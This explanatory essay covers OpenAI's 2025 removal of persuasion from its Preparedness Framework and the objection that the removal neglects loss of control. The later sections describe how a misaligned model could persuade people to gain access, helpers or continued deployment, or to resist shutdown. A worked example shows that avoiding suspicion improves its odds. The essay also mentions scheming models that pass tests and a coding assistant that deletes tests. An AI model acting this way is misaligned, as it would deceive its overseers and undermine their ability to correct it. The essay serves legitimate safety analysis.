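# The objection that removing persuasion from AI safety frameworks neglects loss of control

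## What did OpenAI's framework say about persuasion, and what changed?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. Persuasion, meaning the ability to change what people believe or do through communication, was one of four capability areas in the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI removed it from the categories in the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), issued on April 15, 2025. Its explanation focused mainly on people misusing its products, for instance to run propaganda campaigns. Critics object that a model might also use persuasion to pursue its own aims. They argue that OpenAI gave up its only threshold for a skill that could help such a model escape human control.

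### How a safety framework works

OpenAI starts with a *threat model*, an account of how some capability could lead to severe harm. In its biological weapons example, a person with only basic technical training could get enough help from a model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI then builds *capability tests* for this threat. The tests cover five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the agent, and include practical matters such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it.

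A *capability threshold* is a described level of ability at which extra protection becomes compulsory. OpenAI now has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High once it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI may not release such a model until it has *safeguards* that reduce the risk enough, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring for suspicious use, and limiting who gets access. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

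A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the test results and recommends what to do. It may also order a deeper study when the quick automated tests leave doubt. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Thresholds make a policy like this binding. If a capability has no threshold, a company can study it for years and publish papers about it, but no finding will require the company to hold back a model.

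Harm can come from *misuse*, where a person uses a model as a tool to cause it. For example, a scammer might have a chatbot write ten thousand begging letters, each tailored to its recipient. Harm can also come from *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask a coding assistant to fix software so that it passes its tests, and the assistant might delete the tests, even though nobody meant any harm.

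*Loss of control* is worse than misalignment because people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an operator might switch off an AI agent and then discover that it had already copied itself to a server that nobody at the company can reach. Misalignment does not always lead to this. The programmer whose tests were deleted can still restore them and complain to the developer.

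Persuasion includes both honest argument and *manipulation*, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. OpenAI's 2023 category covered both, and its levels depended on how persuasive a model's content was, whether or not the means were fair.

### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

OpenAI published the first version on December 18, 2023. It had four *tracked categories*, areas in which OpenAI would test its models and apply thresholds: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The persuasion category covered both static content, such as an article, and interactive content, such as a conversation.

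OpenAI graded models on a four-level scale, based on the kind of human persuasion they could mass-produce. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a grassroots campaigner's one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could make persuasion up to its own level of skill almost free.

| Level | Persuasive power of the model's content | OpenAI's reason for the level | Consequence |
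|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "comparable persuasive effectiveness to reading a low-quality article" | Such articles are very common and have little impact | OpenAI could release the model |
| Medium | "comparable persuasive effectiveness to typical human-written content", such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams | OpenAI could release the model |
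| High | "empirically comparable persuasive effectiveness to a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes | No release until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium; tighter security against theft of the model |
| Critical | Enough to make nearly anybody act on a belief that "goes against their natural interest" | A superhuman threat: a weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | No further development, apart from safety work, until safeguards brought the risk down to High; evidence of alignment also required |

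OpenAI planned to score each model twice, once without safeguards, using a version tuned for the harm in question, and once with safeguards in place. The first score determined how the model had to be secured, and the second determined whether it could be released. OpenAI could therefore still release a model that scored High without safeguards if it found safeguards that lowered the score to Medium. Restricting the model to trusted customers might count as one.

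OpenAI worked through a hypothetical case of this sort. Its preparedness team reports that a newly trained model has reached High in persuasion. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, which stops the release and obliges the company to protect the model from thieves, probably including foreign disinformation groups. Staff propose safeguards, leadership agrees, and the board lets the decision stand. The team keeps testing, and the company releases the model only after an outside auditor confirms that it is at Medium with the safeguards in place.

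It is less clear how anyone would have recognized a High model. OpenAI did not explain what a "country-wide change agent" is, and there is an enormous gap between such a person and the writer of a typical op-ed. OpenAI itself called the levels in all four categories speculative.

Most of this concerns people misusing a model. OpenAI's reasons for the levels are about campaigns, scammers and hostile states. But a few parts of the 2023 category went beyond misuse, and those parts bear directly on the later dispute.

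OpenAI filed its tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) under persuasion. Its mock scorecard, which illustrated what results might look like, included two sample tests that targeted OpenAI's own employees. In one, the model tries to convince staff to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new location. In the other, testers instruct ChatGPT to insert a hidden backdoor into the code it writes, and see whether employees run it. A model that persuaded an engineer to move its weights outside the company would have gone a long way toward escaping, using only persuasion. The scorecard used placeholder figures and does not establish that OpenAI ever ran either test, but it does show that someone at OpenAI had thought of the problem in 2023 and had put it under persuasion.

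For any category at the Critical level, OpenAI said it would also need dependable evidence that the model was aligned well enough not to start Critical-level tasks without explicit instruction. For persuasion, this meant evidence that a superhuman persuader would not start persuading people on its own initiative. This condition concerned *propensity*, how likely a model is to do something unprompted, while the rest of the scale dealt only with capability.

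### The ratings from 2024 to early 2025

OpenAI did use the scale. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the second version, lists the releases for which OpenAI had published findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The ratings are in the system cards, the safety reports that accompany releases.

GPT-4o, whose system card came out in August 2024, only just reached Medium for persuasion. OpenAI compared how much articles and conversations from the model and from humans affected people's political opinions. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. The model's voice mode rated Low for persuasion. GPT-4o rated Low in every other category, so persuasion alone raised its overall rating to Medium.

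OpenAI also rated its reasoning model o1 Medium for persuasion in December 2024. Among other tests, it compared o1's arguments with replies that people had posted on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and placed the model at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of the human writers. In the first two months of 2025, the company gave the same rating to o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

Medium was the highest level at which OpenAI allowed itself to release a model, so its products were one level below a persuasion score that would have prevented their release. The gap between those levels was large, so the models were not necessarily close to crossing it. But OpenAI had working tests for persuasion when it removed the category, and its models scored as high there as in any other category.

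### The change of April 15, 2025

The second version has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also created *research categories*, areas that it studies as possible severe risks but that have no thresholds of their own. There are five:

- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation
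- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

Persuasion appears in neither list. It is the only one of the four original categories from 2023 that OpenAI removed from the framework altogether. Cybersecurity stayed, and so did the biological and chemical part of the weapons category, while the nuclear and radiological part became a research category. OpenAI divided model autonomy into self-improvement, which it tracks, and two research categories.

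OpenAI said it removed persuasion because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion." The framework now deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk must meet five criteria to become a tracked category.

OpenAI said it would handle them elsewhere, and named several places:

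- The Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. The company cited it for a ban on using its products to manipulate political views.
- Its usage rules, which restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.
- Its investigations of misuse, including work to detect and disrupt influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

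OpenAI also said it would keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional well-being. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops technical standards for showing where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

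Almost all of these measures apply to users or to the public's ability to recognize AI content. The rule against campaigning restricts customers, and investigations of influence operations are meant to identify the people behind a set of accounts. The Model Spec is a partial exception because it describes how the model itself should act, and the continuing research might reveal a model that is worryingly persuasive. But neither sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must stop and add safeguards.

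OpenAI's note on persuasion mentions misuse but not misalignment. The omission stands out because elsewhere in the same document OpenAI considers two sets of safeguards for its tracked categories, one against a malicious user and one against a misaligned model that causes the harm by itself.

Persuasion was not one of the research categories either. For those, OpenAI committed to developing threat models, improving its measurements and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible, and the Safety Advisory Group received periodic reviews that could lead to a change in the framework. OpenAI's promise to publish test results with major releases covered only tracked categories. The company could still test persuasion and report the results, but the framework no longer required it to do either.

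OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. Every persuasion rating it had published for a major model was Medium, so that rating would have disappeared even if OpenAI had kept the persuasion category.

OpenAI also changed its rule on releases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. This overstates the change, because the 2023 rules already allowed OpenAI to release a model that scored High without safeguards once safeguards had brought it down to Medium. OpenAI may also relax its requirements in response to a rival only if it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does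 not meaningfully rise, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These changes don't affect persuasion, because the framework no longer sets any requirement for it.

### What has happened since

In May 2026 OpenAI included a related category in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company wrote this framework to meet its legal obligations, chiefly under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists four risks: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) attacks, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation". OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behavior, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

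The other three risks each have three tiers of severity, but harmful manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The company says it will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework for the most serious dangers, so the legal document does not replace that older policy. Manipulation is thus back on a published OpenAI list of risks, but OpenAI has set no level of manipulative ability that would delay a release.

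On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It had begun a review of its safeguards because one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there were early signs that another, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework and promised a revision that would combine monitoring, alignment work and security across training and deployment. The announcement does not mention persuasion. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewriting was already under way.

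Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the old thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, the company declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement for the definition. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a further account of its safeguards organized by stage, from research through internal use to public release. No third version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the April 15, 2025 version, which has no persuasion category, seems to be the current one.

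## What do the critics object to?

Critics of the change made two objections that are easy to confuse. Some worried that people such as propagandists and political operatives would use OpenAI's models to sway the public. Others worried that the models might persuade people in pursuit of goals of their own. OpenAI's explanation addressed only the first worry.

### Propaganda and elections

The day after OpenAI published the new version, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Most of the comments on persuasion concerned its effect on the public.

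The article quotes Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, among the critics, but he mostly described what had happened. He said OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion out of its core risks, and might now treat it as an issue for society and regulators or fold it into its existing usage guidelines. He added that nobody yet knew how this would work in politics, where the persuasive power of AI is "still a contested issue."

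Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, was much harsher. She called the framework an example of the technology industry's hubris and said OpenAI had ignored context. Persuasion, she argued, can be far more dangerous to children, to people who understand little about AI, and to people under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought OpenAI was wrong to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive.

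Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a wider pattern of companies dropping a risk from their own rules just as their models approach it. Persuasion fits this pattern only in part, because OpenAI's persuasion ratings for its main models had stayed at Medium.

Goldman and Kahn also quoted a defender of the change, an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI. He thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through the terms of service. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent danger than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion can indeed help or harm. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, but a propagandist could use much the same skill.

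His defense works fairly well against the misuse objection, because OpenAI can close a propagandist's account. But terms of service bind only customers, so they don't cover a model that misleads an engineer about whether giving it more access is safe. His point about the difficulty of testing, however, applies just as much to a model acting on its own.

### A model that could convince almost anyone

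Of the critics, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter that follows AI developers closely, came closest to the loss-of-control objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). He accepted some of OpenAI's other cuts, including the demotion of nuclear and radiological risks, but not the removal of persuasion. Persuasion had been one of his favorite parts of the 2023 framework, partly because other developers' frameworks lacked it.

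He starts from the old Critical level, which on the 2023 scale meant a superhuman persuader. He argues that if people are free to talk to such a model, it can presumably convince them of almost anything, including that it is not at the Critical level. It might also be able to convince other AI systems.

This is a problem for his own side, because if a model can talk its assessors out of a Critical rating, a persuasion threshold fails where people need it most. The threshold helps only if testers catch the model before it becomes that persuasive, or if they judge it by what it gets strangers to do and ignore the impressions of anyone who has chatted with it.

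Mowshowitz also questions whether people could undo the harm. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", which is the only technical ground he could find for leaving persuasion out. He sees the sense of the rule, since a harm that people can notice and cope with may not belong in a framework for catastrophes. But people have to want to fix a harm, and persuasion can change what they want. A company's board could cut off a model's access to its servers in an afternoon, but it won't if the model has convinced the board that the access is harmless. Mowshowitz thinks this problem begins well below the Critical level, though he gives no argument for where.

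He partly agrees with OpenAI that many persuasion problems need solutions from society as a whole. For a model that writes about as persuasively as a typical op-ed, he would leave the work to the public and to other teams at OpenAI. He does not believe any society could cope with a Critical persuader, even with advance warning, and he thinks OpenAI should not pass responsibility for a High one to the public either. OpenAI's own examples of societal work support him. A label saying that a machine wrote an article may help its readers, but it does not help someone who already knows she is talking to a chatbot and finds it convincing.

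Finally, he argues that a developer should measure a risk long before it becomes a problem, which he sees as the whole purpose of a preparedness framework. He fears that OpenAI will postpone this work until it is too late. He connects this to OpenAI also deleting its 2023 promise to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. In his reading, the company now plans to revise the framework once such a danger becomes known.

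The argument about timing can work even if no existing model is dangerous, and OpenAI had rated its models two levels below Critical. But it needs some reason to expect that persuasive skill will keep growing until it reaches High and beyond, and Mowshowitz doesn't give one. Perhaps people are too stubborn for anyone, human or machine, to talk nearly all of them into acting against their own interests. If so, no model will ever reach the Critical level, and the case for a threshold has to rest on weaker and more selective persuasion.

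### What Mowshowitz leaves unsaid

Mowshowitz does not explain how a model would gain allies or resources. Changing people's minds would not give the model power unless they then did something for it, such as giving it access or money, or arguing against switching it off. He doesn't describe whom the model would approach or what it would ask for.

He also barely discusses the words "whatever it wants". Most of his argument would still apply if a human user chose the target and the message. An extremely persuasive model with no aims of its own would be dangerous mainly because people could misuse it. His argument becomes one about loss of control only if he adds that the model has aims its developer did not intend and is inclined to pursue them by persuading people.

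His earlier post, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), goes a little further, and in 2025 he wrote that he still stood by essentially all of it. He argued that no interaction is safe with a model anywhere near Critical, and he urged developers to delete such a model unless they had a very robust plan and nobody had yet come under its influence. He also wrote that any AI with some persuasive ability will get some humans to help it become more persuasive, even if it isn't trying to. This at least begins to explain how an AI would gain human allies. He also listed methods that testers would probably leave out, including blackmail, bribery, seduction and faked evidence that other people agree.

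In the same post, he criticized the persuasion category that he later defended. He found its levels far too vague and "country-wide change agent" an odd term. He wanted the levels to specify how many people a model should be able to persuade, of what, and under which conditions, so restoring the 2023 text word for word would not have satisfied him.

### Other critics in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since taken up the part of the problem that Mowshowitz left open, though OpenAI's decision is not their main subject. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) argues that the literature has paid much attention to people misusing AI to manipulate others but has neglected manipulation by misaligned systems acting on their own. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) still found the threat underexplored more than a year later,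 because AI safety researchers tend to study technical sabotage while social scientists study elections and attitudes. That division may also explain why so many of the first reactions to OpenAI's change were about propaganda.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) criticized OpenAI's policy directly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They compared it with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT and graded how strongly OpenAI had committed to evaluating each. They concluded that the framework allows but does not require evaluation of influence at scale, targeted manipulation and the loss of human agency, and that it requests some research on AI systems that pursue their own goals against human ones.

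Coggins and colleagues read OpenAI's framework as requesting evaluations of its tracked categories without requiring them, and as letting the chief executive make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. If they are right, restoring persuasion as a tracked category would create a regular test and a presumption against releasing a dangerously persuasive model, but the chief executive could still set that presumption aside.

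### The objection in full

None of these critics sets out the complete loss-of-control objection. Put together from their arguments and the text of the framework, it runs as follows:

1. OpenAI's published reasons for removing persuasion do not consider a model that persuades people for its own ends. *(Textual)*
2. A misaligned model could gain power by persuading people, because people control much of what it would need, including the decision to keep it running. *(Conceptual)*
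3. Models are skilled enough to do this, or may become so, and some may try. *(Empirical)*
4. The harm may be severe and irreversible, since the model may have persuaded the very people who would have to undo it. *(Partly conceptual, partly empirical)*
5. No other category in the framework measures this ability against a threshold. *(Textual)*
6. A developer should set a threshold for an ability that could lead to severe and irreversible harm, and should do so before its models have that ability. *(Conceptual)*

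Therefore, OpenAI's reasons do not justify leaving persuasion without a threshold, and its framework has a gap where loss of control is concerned.

OpenAI's published reasons for removing persuasion do not address the possibility that a model might pursue aims of its own. Critics overstate this if they say that the company mentioned only misuse, because it also referred to its research on emotional well-being and on bias in its products. The omission doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI considered the possibility, and the company may have decided privately that its other categories were enough. But it did not publish that argument in April 2025, and its legal framework of May 2026 again explained manipulation in terms of influence operations. The monitoring after release that OpenAI favors in that framework would come too late if a model had already won over OpenAI's own staff.

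The claim is only that no other category measures the ability. OpenAI's framework does partly cover it, since it includes successful social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy and deception in its definition of undermining safeguards, though both are only research categories.

A critic can show that OpenAI's explanation was incomplete by showing that persuasion could serve a misaligned model and that OpenAI did not discuss this. To argue that OpenAI should bring back the persuasion category, the critic also needs evidence about what models can do and are inclined to do, and must show that the harm would be hard to reverse. Reasonable people can disagree about these additional points even if they agree about what OpenAI wrote.

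### The case that the new version took misalignment more seriously

Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), took nearly the opposite view of the removal, writing "this seems right to me". He was somewhat worried about models' ability to manipulate and deceive, but much less about their ability to change people's views, which he took to be OpenAI's focus. He agreed with the removal even though he called OpenAI very untrustworthy on AI safety in the same post.

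He thought the revision dealt with misalignment much better than the old version. In 2023 OpenAI gave the subject a single sentence, which required evidence of alignment at the Critical level. It did not explain how to tell whether a model met that requirement, or how sure the company would have to be. In 2025 OpenAI recognized that a misaligned model might cause harm while the company was using it internally, and described several kinds of safeguard. This suggests a reply to the critics. If persuasion matters mostly as a tool of misaligned models, it may be better to guard against misalignment directly than to keep a persuasion category built around op-eds and campaigners.

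Stein-Perlman himself gives reasons not to rely too heavily on that reply. As he reads the framework, it clearly requires safeguards against misalignment only when OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz noticed this too and found it odd, because OpenAI acknowledges that several of its categories carry misalignment risks. A model that was excellent at persuasion but mediocre at hacking might never trigger the safeguards. This gap has narrowed in practice, since OpenAI now rates its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, but the trigger still doesn't depend on persuasion.

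He was also unimpressed by the safeguards. OpenAI would accept any of several claims as sufficient, including some based on how the model behaves in tests. A model that was *scheming*, or hiding its real aims from its developer, could misbehave too rarely for any test to catch. Another acceptable claim is that human and AI overseers will detect and stop any harm. The human overseers are among the people a misaligned model would have most reason to persuade, so a company that relies on them needs to know how persuasive its model is.

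Stein-Perlman's distinction between changing people's views and manipulating them still matters for what critics should ask for. A model could do poorly on the tests of political persuasion and Reddit arguments that OpenAI used for its old ratings, yet be very good at convincing a tired engineer that a security warning is a false alarm. If loss of control is the concern, OpenAI would need a different test.

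## How could persuading people help a misaligned model escape control?

A misaligned model could have almost any aim, but staying switched on and having money and computing power would help it with nearly all of them. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behavior in AI systems, adds influence over people to this list, because people can keep a model running and give it resources.

For now, people own the data centers, approve the payments and decide which models to withdraw. A misaligned model might bypass them by hacking, or persuade them to help.

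### How the idea developed

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that an AI far smarter than humans would persuade the people guarding it to let it out of a sealed computer, even if they talked to it only by text. To test this, he played the AI in private chats of at least two hours, each against a "gatekeeper" who was sure they would refuse to release him. He promised to pay the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 if he failed to persuade them. Both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

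The players agreed never to reveal what they had said, so nobody else can judge how Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeepers. He himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence." The gatekeepers risked very little by releasing him, because he was a man playing an AI. The rules he wrote up after the second game also removed most of the protection a real company would have, since the gatekeeper had to keep talking and could not consult friends or check the AI's claims independently. Others have played since, and one described losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The games suggest that someone can be sure of refusing and still give in, but they are weak evidence of how often this would happen when something was at stake.

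Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) included persuasion in a broader theory of how an AI might take power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter most. One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization combined can do.

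Later writers thought much less might be enough. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected persuasion technology to improve slowly and defenses to improve with it, but argued that even small gains matter. He thought software that coached users well enough to make their requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that evolution should have made people hard to sway through short conversations with parties they don't trust. But friends and partners seem to influence us a great deal over months or years, and an AI companion could spend that much time with millions of people.

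Kokotajlo and Barnes were mostly worried about what ideologies, companies and governments would do with persuasive AI. These uses contribute to loss of control less directly, because a society that reasons badly will be slower to notice that its AI systems are going wrong. Barnes guessed that persuasion, as a separate problem, was about a tenth as large as the standard danger of misaligned AI. She also thought it reasonable to guess that a quarter of the catastrophes in which alignment fails would involve society-wide persuasion.

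Two other texts directly address AI systems that seek power for themselves. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in April 2021) considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out his premises and lists his examples of such tasks, which include persuasion, scientific research, strategy and engineering.

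Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems would not need to be smarter than people to defeat humanity. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He assumes for the sake of argument that the copies are hostile and work together, and leaves the reasons they might do so for later essays.

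Over twenty years, writers went from imagining a superhuman mind persuading the one person guarding it to imagining something more like a huge staff of capable remote workers. If the later writers are right, a capability threshold set at superhuman persuasion would come too late.

### Four pathways

Persuasion could help a misaligned model in at least four ways, and they call for quite different levels of skill.

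| Pathway | Whom the model must persuade | How strongly | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting helpers | A few people out of a very large number | Strongly if they must take risks or stay loyal; weakly if the task looks harmless | A way to stay in touch, and a plan for the helpers to carry out |
| Obtaining money, computing power or access | Someone who controls the resource, such as an engineer or a finance manager | Moderately, and perhaps only once | The skill to use what it gets, and weak checks on approvals |
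| Staying deployed | Those who could correct or withdraw it, or users who can put pressure on them | Weakly, since doubt or delay may be enough | Usefulness, and few visible failures |
| Swaying decisions in a company or government | Leaders or their advisers | Weakly over many small decisions; very strongly for one drastic decision | A trusted role as an adviser, and knowledge of the organization |

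A model would recruit helpers by talking to a great many people, a few of whom would come to believe in its cause or its promises. It would then ask those few to do things that require a body or a legal identity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a rogue AI would depend on people for physical work until robots are as dexterous and common as humans. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent servers and buy property where the AIs run beyond their developers' reach. The authorities would struggle to detect or deal with this because everything would officially belong to humans.

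But to organize a hundred people who have each had a moving conversation with a separate copy of it, a model would need some way to keep track of them, contact them again and give them coordinated instructions. A developer who controls the model's memory and connections can make that difficult.

A misaligned model may need to persuade only one person to get money, computing power or access. For example, a software agent might ask for wider permissions, and the engineer in charge might grant them to save time. The agent could then use the new systems it can reach to run a copy of itself where nobody is monitoring it, or to pay for other things it needs. The weight-copying test in OpenAI's 2023 mock scorecard was of this kind.

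How persuasive the model must be depends a lot on the company's rules. Suppose an engineer would wrongly approve such a request 1% of the time. If the company requires two engineers to approve it and they judge independently, the request gets through once in 10,000 tries. But if both engineers ask the same model whether the request is safe, they may well make the same mistake, and the rate could rise back toward 1%.

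The third pathway starts when someone has a reason to retrain, restrict or withdraw the model. The model persuades the people responsible that the problem is minor or that they cannot do without the model, so they put off the decision and it stays in use. Carlsmith argues that a misaligned system with long-term goals may work toward deployment, because deployment gives it more influence over the world. Such a system would have reason to behave well in tests, show how useful it is and convince people that it shares their aims. Its developer may already be inclined to keep it deployed, to make a profit and keep up with competitors.

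Carlsmith adds that such a system would have an incentive to appeal to people's moral concern for it, whether or not that concern was justified, though he expects it sometimes will be. Barnes imagined companies using popular companion chatbots to fight regulation by making users feel sorry for a companion that was "afraid" of being shut down. A misaligned model could try the same thing on its own behalf. This pathway requires the least persuasive skill, because the model keeps running if people do nothing. It also overlaps with scheming, since a model that behaves well in tests may never need to argue for anything.

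In the fourth pathway, leaders come to rely on a model for advice that leans toward weaker oversight or more power for AI systems, and their subordinates carry out the resulting decisions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that in a strongly hierarchical company or government, influencing the people at the top is enough. Its example is a dictator who helps an AI in exchange for technological or political advantages. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) similarly cites the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala's point that manipulating a few people could be catastrophic if they hold positions of power.

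*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, applies this to the heads of AI companies. It suggests they may be unusually easy to persuade, because people who expect AI to go well are more likely to end up running such companies, and because they are biased toward things they helped create. This is only a suspicion about their psychology. Chief executives also have boards, lawyers and rivals, and one who suddenly ordered the security team to stand down would attract much more attention than one who made a series of small concessions over a year.

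### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model looks for helpers in 10 million conversations and succeeds in 1 of every 100,000. It would gain 100 helpers. Testers could easily miss this ability, because if they tried the model on 500 volunteers, they would have only about a 0.5% chance of seeing even one success.

Now suppose the model needs one particular official, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. This model is a thousand times as effective per conversation as the recruiter. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

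The official might also report it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that any attempt to persuade someone risks leaking part of the plan, since some people are harder to persuade than others. Say the official reports 5% of the failed attempts, and the first report ends the effort. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The model succeeds (1%).
- It fails and the official reports it (99% × 5% = 4.95%).
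- It fails and the official says nothing (94.05%), so the model can try again.

The attempts end only when one succeeds or someone reports one, so the chance of eventual success is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%, even if the model can try indefinitely. A modest rate of reporting therefore cuts the model's chances by more than half.

A model could improve its odds by being more persuasive or by giving people less reason to report it. If the success rate rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of eventual success rises from 17% to 51%. If the success rate stays at 1% but the official reports only 1% of failures, the chance rises to 50%. In this example, avoiding suspicion helps about as much as a fivefold increase in the success rate. A test that records only how many people a model persuades would not measure how well it avoids suspicion.

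The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which may overstate the model's chance of success. If 1% of officials would agree on the first day and the rest never would, 50 attempts on the same official would succeed only 1% of the time, even if nobody reported anything. But a model that learned from each refusal might do better than 39%.

Reports would matter even more to the recruiter. If people reported 5% of its failed attempts, 10 million conversations would produce about 500,000 reports. If the first report ended the campaign, the model would recruit 100 helpers on average before then only if people reported about 1 failed attempt in 10 million. A real company probably wouldn't shut down a popular product over one strange complaint, and people can't report an approach they didn't notice. Still, recruiting on this scale would work only if nearly all the failed attempts went unreported.

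Persuading a few people out of many is therefore a different ability from persuading one chosen person. If 1 user in 1,000 has access that the model needs, there is only about a 10% chance that any of its 100 helpers has it. Another model might be unremarkable at persuading strangers but very convincing to an executive it has worked with every day for a year. A developer would need at least two tests to measure both abilities.

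### Could hacking or money replace persuasion?

A misaligned model might escape control without persuading anyone. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that AI could become dangerous in several separate ways, any of which might be enough, so keeping control requires dealing with all of them. Carlsmith likewise lists many sources of power for a misaligned system, including hacking, money, computing power and automated factories. He notes that even when such a system needs human labor, it could pay or threaten people instead of persuading them.

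Hacking is the most obvious substitute for persuasion when a model wants computing power or access. A model that can break into servers, as one of OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, doesn't need to persuade an engineer to let it in. Money can replace some recruiting, since people will do many odd jobs for a stranger who pays. It can also buy political influence through lobbying.

Persuasion is harder to replace when people are deciding whether to keep a model. If a model hacks its way onto another server, its developer will probably search for the hidden copy. If it instead persuades the developer that nothing is wrong, it keeps running, with its budget and access to users intact. Karnofsky describes a partial substitute, in which AIs exploit security holes in a company's servers to appear hard at work for it while pursuing their own plans. But this also works only as long as the company believes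 the AIs are working for it.

Persuasion is not sufficient by itself either, because even a very persuasive model with aims of its own needs a plan, an opportunity and people who can do what it wants. But strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. *Superintelligence 8* explains Bostrom's view that an AI with a few narrow skills might use them to acquire the rest. For instance, a persuasive model could get researchers to improve it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the reverse, where an AI gets money or blackmail material by hacking and then uses it to influence people.

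A persuasion threshold could therefore never prevent loss of control by itself, and a critic who calls persuasion essential for escape is wrong. But the other routes to escape are a poor reason to ignore persuasion. The threshold would matter most for a model that is much better at persuasion than at hacking, since thresholds for other abilities might not catch it.

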